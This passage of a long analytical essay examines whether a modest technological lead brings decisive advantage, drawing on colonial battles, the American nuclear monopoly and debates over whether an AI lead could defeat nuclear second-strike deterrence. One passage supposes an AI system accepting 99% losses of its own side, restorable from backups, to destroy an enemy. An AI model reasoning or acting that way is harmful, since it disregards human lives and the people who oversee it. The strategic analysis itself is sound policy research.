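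To produce those losses, each of Kitchener's soldiers would have had to be about 56 times as effective as each Mahdist under Lanchester's linear law and almost 90 times under the square law. Both figures far exceed a threefold lead, but they overstate the weapons' effect because the Mahdists attacked in daylight over ground with little cover. Their exposure multiplied the effect of technology, as Biddle argued exposure did against Iraq in 1991. The battle also ended a campaign of more than two years, during which Kitchener built a railway across the desert to supply his army.

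### When the better-armed side lost

#### Isandlwana

On 22 January 1879 about 20,000 Zulus attacked a British camp at Isandlwana, in Zululand, defended by about 1,800 British and African troops. The British infantry had breech-loading rifles, and the force had two field guns. The Zulus had mainly spears and old muskets. The British commander had taken about half his force away to look for the Zulu army, and nobody had fortified the camp. More than 1,300 of the defenders died, along with at least 1,000 Zulus.

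The Zulus outnumbered the defenders eleven to one, so to hold out the defenders would have needed to be eleven times as effective under the linear law and about 120 times as effective under the square law. Later the same day, at Rorke's Drift, some 150 men with the same rifles held off between 3,000 and 4,000 Zulus from behind barricades of grain bags and biscuit boxes, and lost 17 men. The odds there were at least twenty to one, but position and preparation made more difference than numbers.

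After the Zulu victory, Britain sent reinforcements, destroyed the Zulu capital at Ulundi in July and captured the king. A laggard that wins the first battle can still lose the war if the leader has far more resources and is willing to use them.

#### Adwa

Italy tried to impose a protectorate on Ethiopia, and on 1 March 1896 about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops attacked an Ethiopian army of around 100,000 near Adwa. Italy was an industrial state and had somewhat more field guns at the battle. But Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles from France, Russia and Italy, and most of his soldiers had firearms. The Italian brigades lost contact with one another during a night march through poorly mapped mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

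Before the battle of Adwa, Menelik had bought most of the technology behind Italy's military lead, and Ethiopia's advantage in numbers then decided the battle. Adwa is therefore better evidence of how quickly a military lead can shrink when the leader or its competitors sell weapons to the laggard than of superior technology losing.

### The cases people remember

People know about Cortés and Pizarro because they succeeded, so a list of famous conquests is weak evidence of how often a small force with a modest advantage wins.

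Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and replies that three such conquests from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be luck. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and the Indian Ocean had no counterpart where the Portuguese might have failed. He also reports that he had never heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but guessed that the period would have a third conqueror and then found him.

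That guess is weaker evidence than it looks because a search for successful conquests leaves out the failures, and the same period had many. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men, lost around half of them to Maya warriors and died of his wounds. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survivors reached Mexico. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Hoffman adds that the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo, in what is now Angola.

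Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are *occasionally* possible, and one real case is enough to show that, so these failures don't refute the claim. But they do mean that the successes alone can't be used to estimate the odds. To estimate them, a historian would have to list every expedition of the period with its numbers, weapons, allies and result. People also remember failures selectively. They remember Isandlwana because it surprised them, and have forgotten many colonial battles that the better-armed side won as expected.

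### How large the gaps were

| Case | Better-armed side | Opponents | Had the opponents long known this kind of weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 Europeans, about 75,000 allies | 80,000 to 300,000 | No |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 | 5,000 to 6,000, with a larger army nearby | No |
| Malacca, 1511 | outnumbered nearly 20 to 1 | | Yes |
| China, 1839–42 | about 20,000 | about 800,000 on paper | Yes, except for steamships |
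| Omdurman, 1898 | about 26,000 | about 52,000 | Rifles and artillery, yes |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | about 1,800 | about 20,000 | Older firearms only |
| Adwa, 1896 | about 17,000 | about 100,000 | Yes, and they had bought their own |

The Europeans at Tenochtitlan were outnumbered by between about 90 and 330 to one, but the odds fall to between even and four to one when their allies are included. The technological gap was larger than Kokotajlo's description suggests. People in the Old World had used iron for more than two thousand years, while the Aztecs had no iron weapons, horses or guns. By the thirty-year standard of his earlier argument, that is an enormous lead. The Spaniards could still be killed one at a time, which limited their advantage in any single fight, but the Aztecs could not have closed the gap in a few more years.

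None of the seven cases involved a rival that was only months behind the leader and could build the same weapons. Other wars come closer. In the early 1470s Uzun Hasan, a ruler in Iran, could not oppose the Ottomans because he lacked their firearms. He asked Venice for guns and experts with little immediate result, but by the 1480s his successor had hired Ottoman and Egyptian specialists and was casting his own artillery.

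Babur, the founder of the Mughal Empire, used cannons and matchlock guns when he defeated the much richer Sultan of Delhi at Panipat in 1526. Subrahmanyam and Parker think his cavalry and archers contributed more to the victory than the guns did. Within about a decade firearms were common in the armies of northern India, and by 1540 Sher Shah, an Afghan rival who also had artillery, had driven Babur's son into exile.

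Prussia and Austria were even more closely matched. At Königgrätz in July 1866, each side had more than 200,000 men. Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles, which they could fire lying down and several times as fast as the Austrians could fire their muzzle-loaders. Austria had seen the Prussian rifles in use two years earlier, when the two countries fought Denmark together, but had not replaced its muzzle-loaders. The Austrians and their Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, half of them as prisoners, and the Prussians lost about 9,000. Austria made peace within weeks. It gave up Venetia and lost its influence over Germany, but kept the rest of its empire.

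In the same year, France responded to the Prussian rifle by adopting one with about twice the range. Because its artillery had performed badly against Austria's, Prussia replaced much of it with steel breech-loading guns. When the two countries went to war in 1870, France had the better rifle, but Prussia won with better artillery, a faster mobilisation and more men in the field.

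## The American nuclear monopoly and what it bought

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the Americans could destroy a city with a single aircraft. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses this period as a rough historical parallel to a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, but it never dominated the Soviet Union.

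### Bombs and bombers

The monopoly began with very few bombs. The official counts come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Older estimates, such as those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, are higher.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, older estimate | Total explosive yield (million tons of TNT) |
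|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two series probably differ because the official one counts bombs in the middle of the year and the other counts them at the end. In mid-1948 the whole stockpile had less than half the explosive power of the 2.7 million tons of bombs the Allies dropped on Europe in the Second World War. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, in September 1945, when there was material for one or two bombs, the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. It did not have 123 until about the beginning of 1949.

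Only specially modified B-29s could carry the atomic bomb, and in early 1948 the air force had enough of them for one bomb group, with six trained crews. A team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb, and that spring the only team was in the Pacific for tests. Because the B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from America, it needed bases in places such as Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. Charles Lindbergh inspected the bomber force in 1948 and reported that its average pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. By January 1949 the air force had more than 120 modified bombers.

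### What planners thought the bombs could do

In early 1949 the main American war plan, Trojan, assigned 133 atomic bombs to 70 Soviet cities, eight of them to Moscow. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated the results on the assumption that every bomb would reach its target.

The Harmon Report, a 1949 US military study, estimated that the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It predicted that the attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Most Soviet people would become more willing to fight, and the army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, although fuel shortages would gradually weaken it. This forecast was believable because the Soviet Union had just won a war in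 which it lost more than 20 million people.

The committee still thought the bomb very valuable, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. The air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, protested that the committee's conclusions were too pessimistic. Another study for the Joint Chiefs, in January 1950, dropped the assumption that every bomb would reach its target. It estimated that 70 to 85% of the attacking aircraft would hit their targets and that the force might lose 30 to 50% of its bombers. It also concluded that the force lacked the supplies for an offensive of the planned size.

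### Berlin and other crises

American leaders hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 with that hope, but the meeting ended without agreement. In 1946 the Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It did withdraw its troops from northern Iran that year, after American protests and an Iranian promise of an oil concession. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have not found one. The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe either, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

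The most direct test of the monopoly came in Berlin, which the wartime allies had divided although it lay inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and barge routes to the western sectors. President Harry Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and he refused to give the air force custody of the weapons.

American and British aircraft supplied the city instead. The Joint Chiefs had doubted that the airlift could work for long, but at its height it used 300 cargo planes and delivered more than 5,600 tons a day. The Soviet Union reopened the land routes in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting the planes down, but it did not prevent the blockade, and the airlift alone is a good explanation for why the blockade ended.

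The monopoly's greatest achievement may have been deterring a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. That is hard to establish, because American studies at the time predicted that Soviet leaders would avoid a major war for several years anyway.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces this idea through the armed forces. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman and marked the passages on striking first for his attention. By March 1950, the U.S. Naval Institute (1950) was complaining of a flood of articles favouring the free use of atomic air power.

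Truman rejected preventive war and wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended such a war in a 1950 interview, Vandenberg removed him.

According to *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war in order to prevent one. He expected the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy under that threat.

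*NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, gives the fullest official reasons for rejecting preventive war. Its military argument resembles the Harmon committee's. Atomic attacks alone would not force a surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, so a long war would follow and devastate Western Europe. The paper also argues that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans and that a peaceful order would be hard to build afterwards. It treats these moral and political objections as enough to rule out an attack unless a Soviet one was imminent. But officials expected a long and terrible war, so their scruples were never tested by the prospect of a quick victory.

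The council also acknowledged that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force agreements on the Soviet Union. So it had ruled out Russell's approach as well, although a threat would have been much less destructive than a war.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin ordered an all-out atomic programme in August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, had also passed on secrets. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki and had about the same yield.

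The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. On that estimate, espionage saved one to two years and shortened the monopoly by between a fifth and a third.

Spies could not supply uranium, and the Soviet Union had little of it in 1945. It got much of what it needed from captured German stocks and from mines in Eastern Europe. It also had to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. A shortage of materials therefore seems to have slowed the Soviet programme more than a shortage of ideas, much as a shortage of chips might slow a trailing AI developer that has stolen the leader's algorithms. But the Soviet government could overcome its shortage by spending heavily and using prison labour.

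The Soviet test came "far sooner than Washington thought was possible", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. That was true of most of Washington, but not of the air force. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee expected a Soviet bomb in 10 to 15 years, while the air force thought it could come as early as 1949.

An American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test on 3 September 1949, when its air filters picked up about twenty times the normal radioactivity. Even then, some senior officials did not believe that the monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, expects a rival's superintelligence to leave no comparable trace. A leading AI developer might therefore keep acting as if it had a monopoly after losing it.

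### Lags for other weapons

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulates when different states acquired strategically important technologies. For five of these technologies, the table below gives the lag between the first two states to acquire each one, measured between their first tests, launches or deployments.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
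| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | less than 1 month |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Two of the shorter lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of 1953 did not use the two-stage design that allows hydrogen bombs of almost any size, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until three years after the United States. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the first American to orbit flew ten months after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.

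Bostrom infers that if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes days or weeks, one project will probably complete it before any other begins. If it takes years, several projects will probably be under way together. A capped lead belongs to the slower case. Past lags between rivals come from decades when technology advanced at an ordinary pace. If AI sped everything up tenfold, including copying rivals' technology and building factories, the 49 months between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests would shrink to about five.

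### American superiority after 1949

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, according to the estimates in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 | 364 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 | 2,857 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 | 18,829 |
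| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 8 | 24,065 |

The ratio fell while the difference grew, so the American position in this period was weakening by Hirshleifer's ratio formula and strengthening by his difference formula. Neither formula allows for the damage that a few surviving weapons could do.

In 1961, the Soviet Union again threatened Western access to Berlin. American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had no more than about 25 missiles able to reach the United States. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, worked on a plan to destroy the Soviet long-range forces in a small surprise attack. He thought it might well succeed, but a few surviving Soviet weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and shorter-range Soviet weapons threatened Western Europe. President John F. Kennedy never ordered the attack. Missile submarines make such an attack much harder today.

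### Whether superiority wins concessions

A state with more nuclear weapons might get its way without using them. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig defends this view in "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" (2013), which treats a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will accept more risk of war. The state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk, so its opponent should back down more often. Across 20 crises between nuclear states, Kroenig found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its goals.

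Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", published in the same year. They examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 that demanded the target change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats from other states, even when the nuclear state had more nuclear weapons than its target. They argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe because a nuclear attack is a poor way to seize territory and would do the attacker great political damage, so few governments would launch one over an ordinary demand.

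The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it achieves its main aims, which may only be to keep what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands that the other side give something up. Superiority could therefore help a state keep what it has but do little to help it take anything from a rival, which would fit Berlin. Domination requires taking things, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to it.

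Kroenig's study covers only 20 crises, and the Americans often had other advantages in them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and it secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data miss cases where a weaker state gave way before anyone made a threat, and superiority may matter most in those cases.

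### Too few bombs, or a choice not to use them

There are two main explanations for why the monopoly did not bring domination. The first is that the lead was too small in numbers and reach. The evidence for this is strong for the period up to about 1948, when the United States had a few dozen bombs, one bomber group and no way to stop the Soviet army.

The second is that the United States could have dominated and chose not to. It did choose to keep its forces small. Truman held the defence budget to about $15 billion when the Joint Chiefs said they needed $30 billion, and in the early years he hoped for an agreement to ban the bomb. But a larger budget could not have produced hundreds of bombs at once. The plutonium reactors were deteriorating, and operators shut one down in 1946 to preserve it. Much of the sixfold growth in the stockpile between 1948 and 1950 came from designs that used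 scarce material more efficiently.

The second explanation fits 1950 better, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Even then, American officials expected to lose most of Europe at the start of a war, so restraint was not all that held them back. The stockpile did not reach the 133 bombs that Trojan required until the first half of 1949, so the United States spent nearly the whole monopoly acquiring enough bombs for its own war plan.

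## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A few Soviet weapons might have survived an American attack in 1961. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. A state can deter a richer or more technologically advanced rival if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unbearable damage in return, and it would still have a way to fire them.

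Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive even a large lead in AI. They argued this in a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* and in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published in March 2026.

Like Kroenig, Winter-Levy treats a dispute between nuclear states as a contest over who will run more risk of war, but he thinks the result depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on matters Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth and still cannot make it do what they want. A threefold lead in research would be unlikely to produce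 gaps nearly this large soon.

Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly fight a nuclear war over, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to make a nuclear threat believable. If China won the AI race, the United States could still defend its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. So a leader in AI might win one regional war after another without being able to dictate terms to a nuclear rival.

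### Why a disarming strike is so hard

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's weapons before they can be launched, cutting the communications leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down whatever the rival fires.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and they are so quiet that nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could help to find both, since the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. But an attacker would have to find and destroy all the submarines and trucks at about the same time, along with the missiles in fixed silos.

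A state with an AI lead could not fully rehearse a disarming strike, because a full test against a rival's real submarines or command network could look like the start of a war. Its planners would have to rely on simulations of systems that the rival keeps secret. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

The defender has an easier job than the attacker. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, all without AI as good as the attacker's. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a launcher may also move in the time it takes to pass on its position and send a weapon. Better AI may even help the defender hide. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial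 Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British nuclear-armed submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that was meant to pass on launch authority if its leaders had died, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons rely on old, fairly simple technology and are not networked, which leaves less for a hacker to attack. They are less sure how secure the systems that transmit launch orders are.

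Winter-Levy concedes there may be periods when one side is exposed. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. An AI that suddenly got much better at interpreting existing intelligence could open another such period, and the rival might not notice because nothing visible would have changed.

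### What a 95% effective strike would leave

Russia had about 1,530 warheads on 575 deployed long-range launchers in January 2026, according to *Current status*, a running count of Russian nuclear forces. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) cites a higher estimate for Russia of about 1,770 deployed warheads, and about as many for the United States. China has roughly 600 warheads in total, some of which may not be ready to fire.

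| Share of warheads destroyed | Russian warheads left | Chinese warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 153 | 60 |
| 95% | 77 | 30 |
| 99% | 15 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates that most warheads on Russia's submarines and mobile launchers have a yield of about 100 kilotons. That is more than six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

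The warheads on a submarine would also survive or be destroyed together. Russia has 13 missile submarines carrying an estimated 544 warheads, or about 42 each. An attack that destroyed everything except one average submarine would be 97% effective but would leave 42 warheads. A fully loaded submarine of the newest type could carry 96.

Small failure rates add up quickly when there are many targets. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of the 13 submarines, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Its chance of destroying all of them is then 51%. If it must also destroy Russia's 198 mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance against each of the 211 targets, its chance of complete success is 12%. To have a 90% chance of complete success, it would need a 99.95% chance against each target.

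These figures overstate the difficulty in some ways. In peacetime many submarines are in port and most mobile launchers are at their bases. The chances of finding each submarine are also not fully independent, since a method that finds one may find the rest. But a countermeasure that defeats the method may also protect them all, and a state that feared an attack would move more of its weapons out of port and away from their bases.

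Experts disagree about how much it matters to get close to destroying 100% of an enemy's arsenal. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists think an attack that left a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal intact would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, so the difference between a fairly good strike and a very good one matters little. American governments have long taken the other view, known as damage limitation. They see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think a state that can reduce its losses can make more believable threats.

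The size of the lead an attacker needs also depends on who is deciding. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about overcoming nuclear deterrence with AI, points out that an AI system could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups, so it might accept losing 99% of its own side if it destroyed the enemy completely. The essay's author agrees that an attacker who cares less about present losses needs a smaller lead. A democratic government would want to be nearly certain of success before attacking.

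### How AI could lower the price

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case that an AI lead could overcome these obstacles. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle, but that states have lacked the capability because it costs too much. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, testing, software and administrative work that makes military equipment expensive. The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once, including satellites and underwater drones to track hidden weapons, and tens of thousands of interceptors to stop missiles that survived the strike.

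A longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that turning a sufficient AI lead into a usable counterforce capability would take two to five years. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it. Pimpale doesn't expect missile defence to stop an intact arsenal, but it would only have to stop the missiles that survived the strike, perhaps a few dozen.

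Existing American defences could not stop 77 surviving Russian warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. If each interceptor aimed at a different warhead, about 53 would get through. To have a 94% chance of stopping all 77, the United States would need nine interceptors per warhead, or 693 in total, assuming that every attempt was independent and there were no decoys. At the current price of about $70 million each, they would cost $48.5 billion. Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce the price to about $3 million each, which would bring the total down to $2.1 billion.

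An American defence budget can already cover $48.5 billion, so price cannot be the only obstacle. Decoys are cheap and hard to tell from warheads in space, so each one can use up interceptors meant for a real weapon. Winter-Levy says that American officials have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

#### Accuracy

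Pimpale also draws on the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In a 2017 article they argued that better accuracy and sensors were weakening the two ways states protect their nuclear weapons, hardening and hiding them. More accurate missiles also need less explosive power. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

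Accuracy helps most against silos, whose positions everyone knows. But by the Bulletin's estimates, silo-based missiles account for only about a quarter of the warheads that Russia's long-range missiles can carry. Perfect accuracy against silos would leave the other three quarters, unless the attacker also destroyed the submarines and mobile launchers at their bases.

The United States has come close to this position before. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new American missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At the time, the American navy could track nearly all Soviet missile submarines. The United States didn't attack, and nobody knows whether an attack would have worked.

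### The cost-exchange ratio under a cap

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. A rival protecting its second-strike capability can then keep adding missiles, and each dollar it spends forces the leader to spend ten. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader would spend ten cents for each dollar the rival spent.

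That reversal requires the leader's costs to fall a hundredfold relative to its rival's. In general, if an interceptor starts at *c* times the price of a missile and the leader's costs fall by a factor of *s* relative to its rival's, the leader pays *c*/*s* dollars for each dollar the rival spends on missiles. The last two columns of the table show what share of its income the leader must spend to cancel the missiles its rival buys with 1% of its own income.

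| Leader's saving relative to its rival | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles | Share of income, equal economies | Share of income, leader 15 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $10 | 10% | 0.67% |
| 3 times | $3.33 | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 10 times | $1 | 1% | 0.07% |
| 100 times | $0.10 | 0.1% | 0.007% |

With a threefold saving, the leader still pays $3.33 for every dollar its rival spends, and with a tenfold saving it only matches its rival's spending. A capped lead would therefore improve the leader's position but not give it a cost advantage, at least against a rival of similar wealth.

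However, a faster leader's gains add up unless its rival copies them, so a cap on research speed does not by itself limit the saving to threefold. Two other things limit the saving.

#### Costs that AI cannot remove

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending is on mental work. Research and development takes 28 to 48% and administration 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% goes to producing what they sell. If AI made research, development and administration free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. If it also halved production costs, total costs would fall four- to sixfold.

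Pimpale replies that the parts a rocket company buys are expensive for the same reason. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Savings could therefore build up through the whole supply chain. This is a good reason to expect more than a threefold saving, but a hundredfold saving would require AI to remove 99% of the total cost, including materials, factory work and launches.

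His own forecast for ground-based interceptors implies a price reduction of much less than a hundredfold. He thinks an efficient company could make today's $70 million interceptor for about a quarter of the price without AI, so AI would account only for the further fall from $17.5 million to $3 million. Each interceptor now also has its own silo, which costs about $21 million. He expects AI to do little to reduce that price, because most of it is for manual labour and materials, but he suggests that several interceptors could share a silo.

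| What the price includes | Efficient company without AI | With AI | Saving due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor only | $17.5 million | $3 million | 5.8 times |
| Interceptor and a tenth of a silo | $19.6 million | $5.1 million | 3.8 times |
| Interceptor and its own silo | $38.5 million | $24 million | 1.6 times |

Interceptors in orbit would need no silos. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. But most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean missile of a recent type. At Pimpale's price, that is $320 million for each extra missile that the rival launches from the same area at the same time. A network of 100,000 could stop about 62 such missiles. That might be enough against a few dozen surviving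 missiles, but modern missiles that climb faster would require many times as many interceptors.

#### Rivals whose costs also fall

The illustration holds the rival's costs constant, but a rival with its own AI would also build missiles and decoys more cheaply. Suppose the price of an interceptor falls from $70 million to $3 million over five years, and a rival achieves the same savings after a delay. Pimpale estimates the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival that far behind would pay about 1.4 times as much as the leader for similar equipment, or about 2.5 times as much if the price fell that far in two years. For the rival to pay ten times as much, the leader would need to be about 18 months ahead with a two-year fall and 44 months ahead with a five-year fall.

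Pimpale expects missile defences to take three to five years to build, and they are too large to hide. A rival seven months behind would have most of the leader's designs long before the leader finished building, and could expand its arsenal in the meantime. He answers that the leader would respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. That is plausible for software but less convincing for satellites and interceptors, because he expects production lines and rocket launches to limit how quickly they can be deployed.

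Pimpale accepts that a smaller lead makes a disarming strike harder, and that the lagging side's countermeasures can work while the lead is small. But he expects the lead to widen, so his argument is mostly about a lead that compounds.

### Where a modest lead might be enough

A leader with a much larger economy can win a spending contest even if it has to outspend its rival. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could spend ten dollars to cancel each dollar Russia spends on missiles and still use a smaller share of its income. If AI cut the American cost to a third, Russia would have to spend 4.5 times as large a share of its income as the United States to keep up. Russia also has almost no AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to depend on models several years behind the frontier, which could cut the United States' relative costs tenfold or more.

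The United States has had most of this margin for decades without building an effective defence against Russia, so price is again not the only obstacle. It also began the contest far behind, since Russia has already paid for hundreds of missiles.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions for different rivals. China probably has enough AI of its own to keep the United States too uncertain to attack, and China can improve its forces for as long as that uncertainty lasts. Russia might keep its weapons but lose its influence as the leading economies outgrew it. The smaller nuclear states are the most exposed, because a defence could more easily stop their few missiles. A 95% effective strike on a state with 30 warheads would leave it one or two.

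Even a state with a small arsenal has some protection. Other countries might retaliate on its behalf. NATO members, for example, have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The state could also deliver a bomb without a missile.

A rival might also adapt too slowly. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. A government that ignored the problem for five years could lose its second-strike capability to a leader whose advantage never exceeded threefold. He considers this unlikely for a major power, because few things matter more to such a government than keeping that capability. But he and Lalwani say a very fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, could change their conclusion. Even then, the leader's military would need time to test its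 new systems and learn to trust them.

### Wars over an advantage that may never come

States may react to the prospect of losing their second-strike capability long before a rival can destroy it. Pimpale warns that they would have reason to build more weapons, threaten each other's satellites and give leaders less time to decide whether to fire. A reader of his article comments that the danger is therefore much nearer than the mid-2030s, since it requires only that both sides begin to act as if a disarming strike might work.

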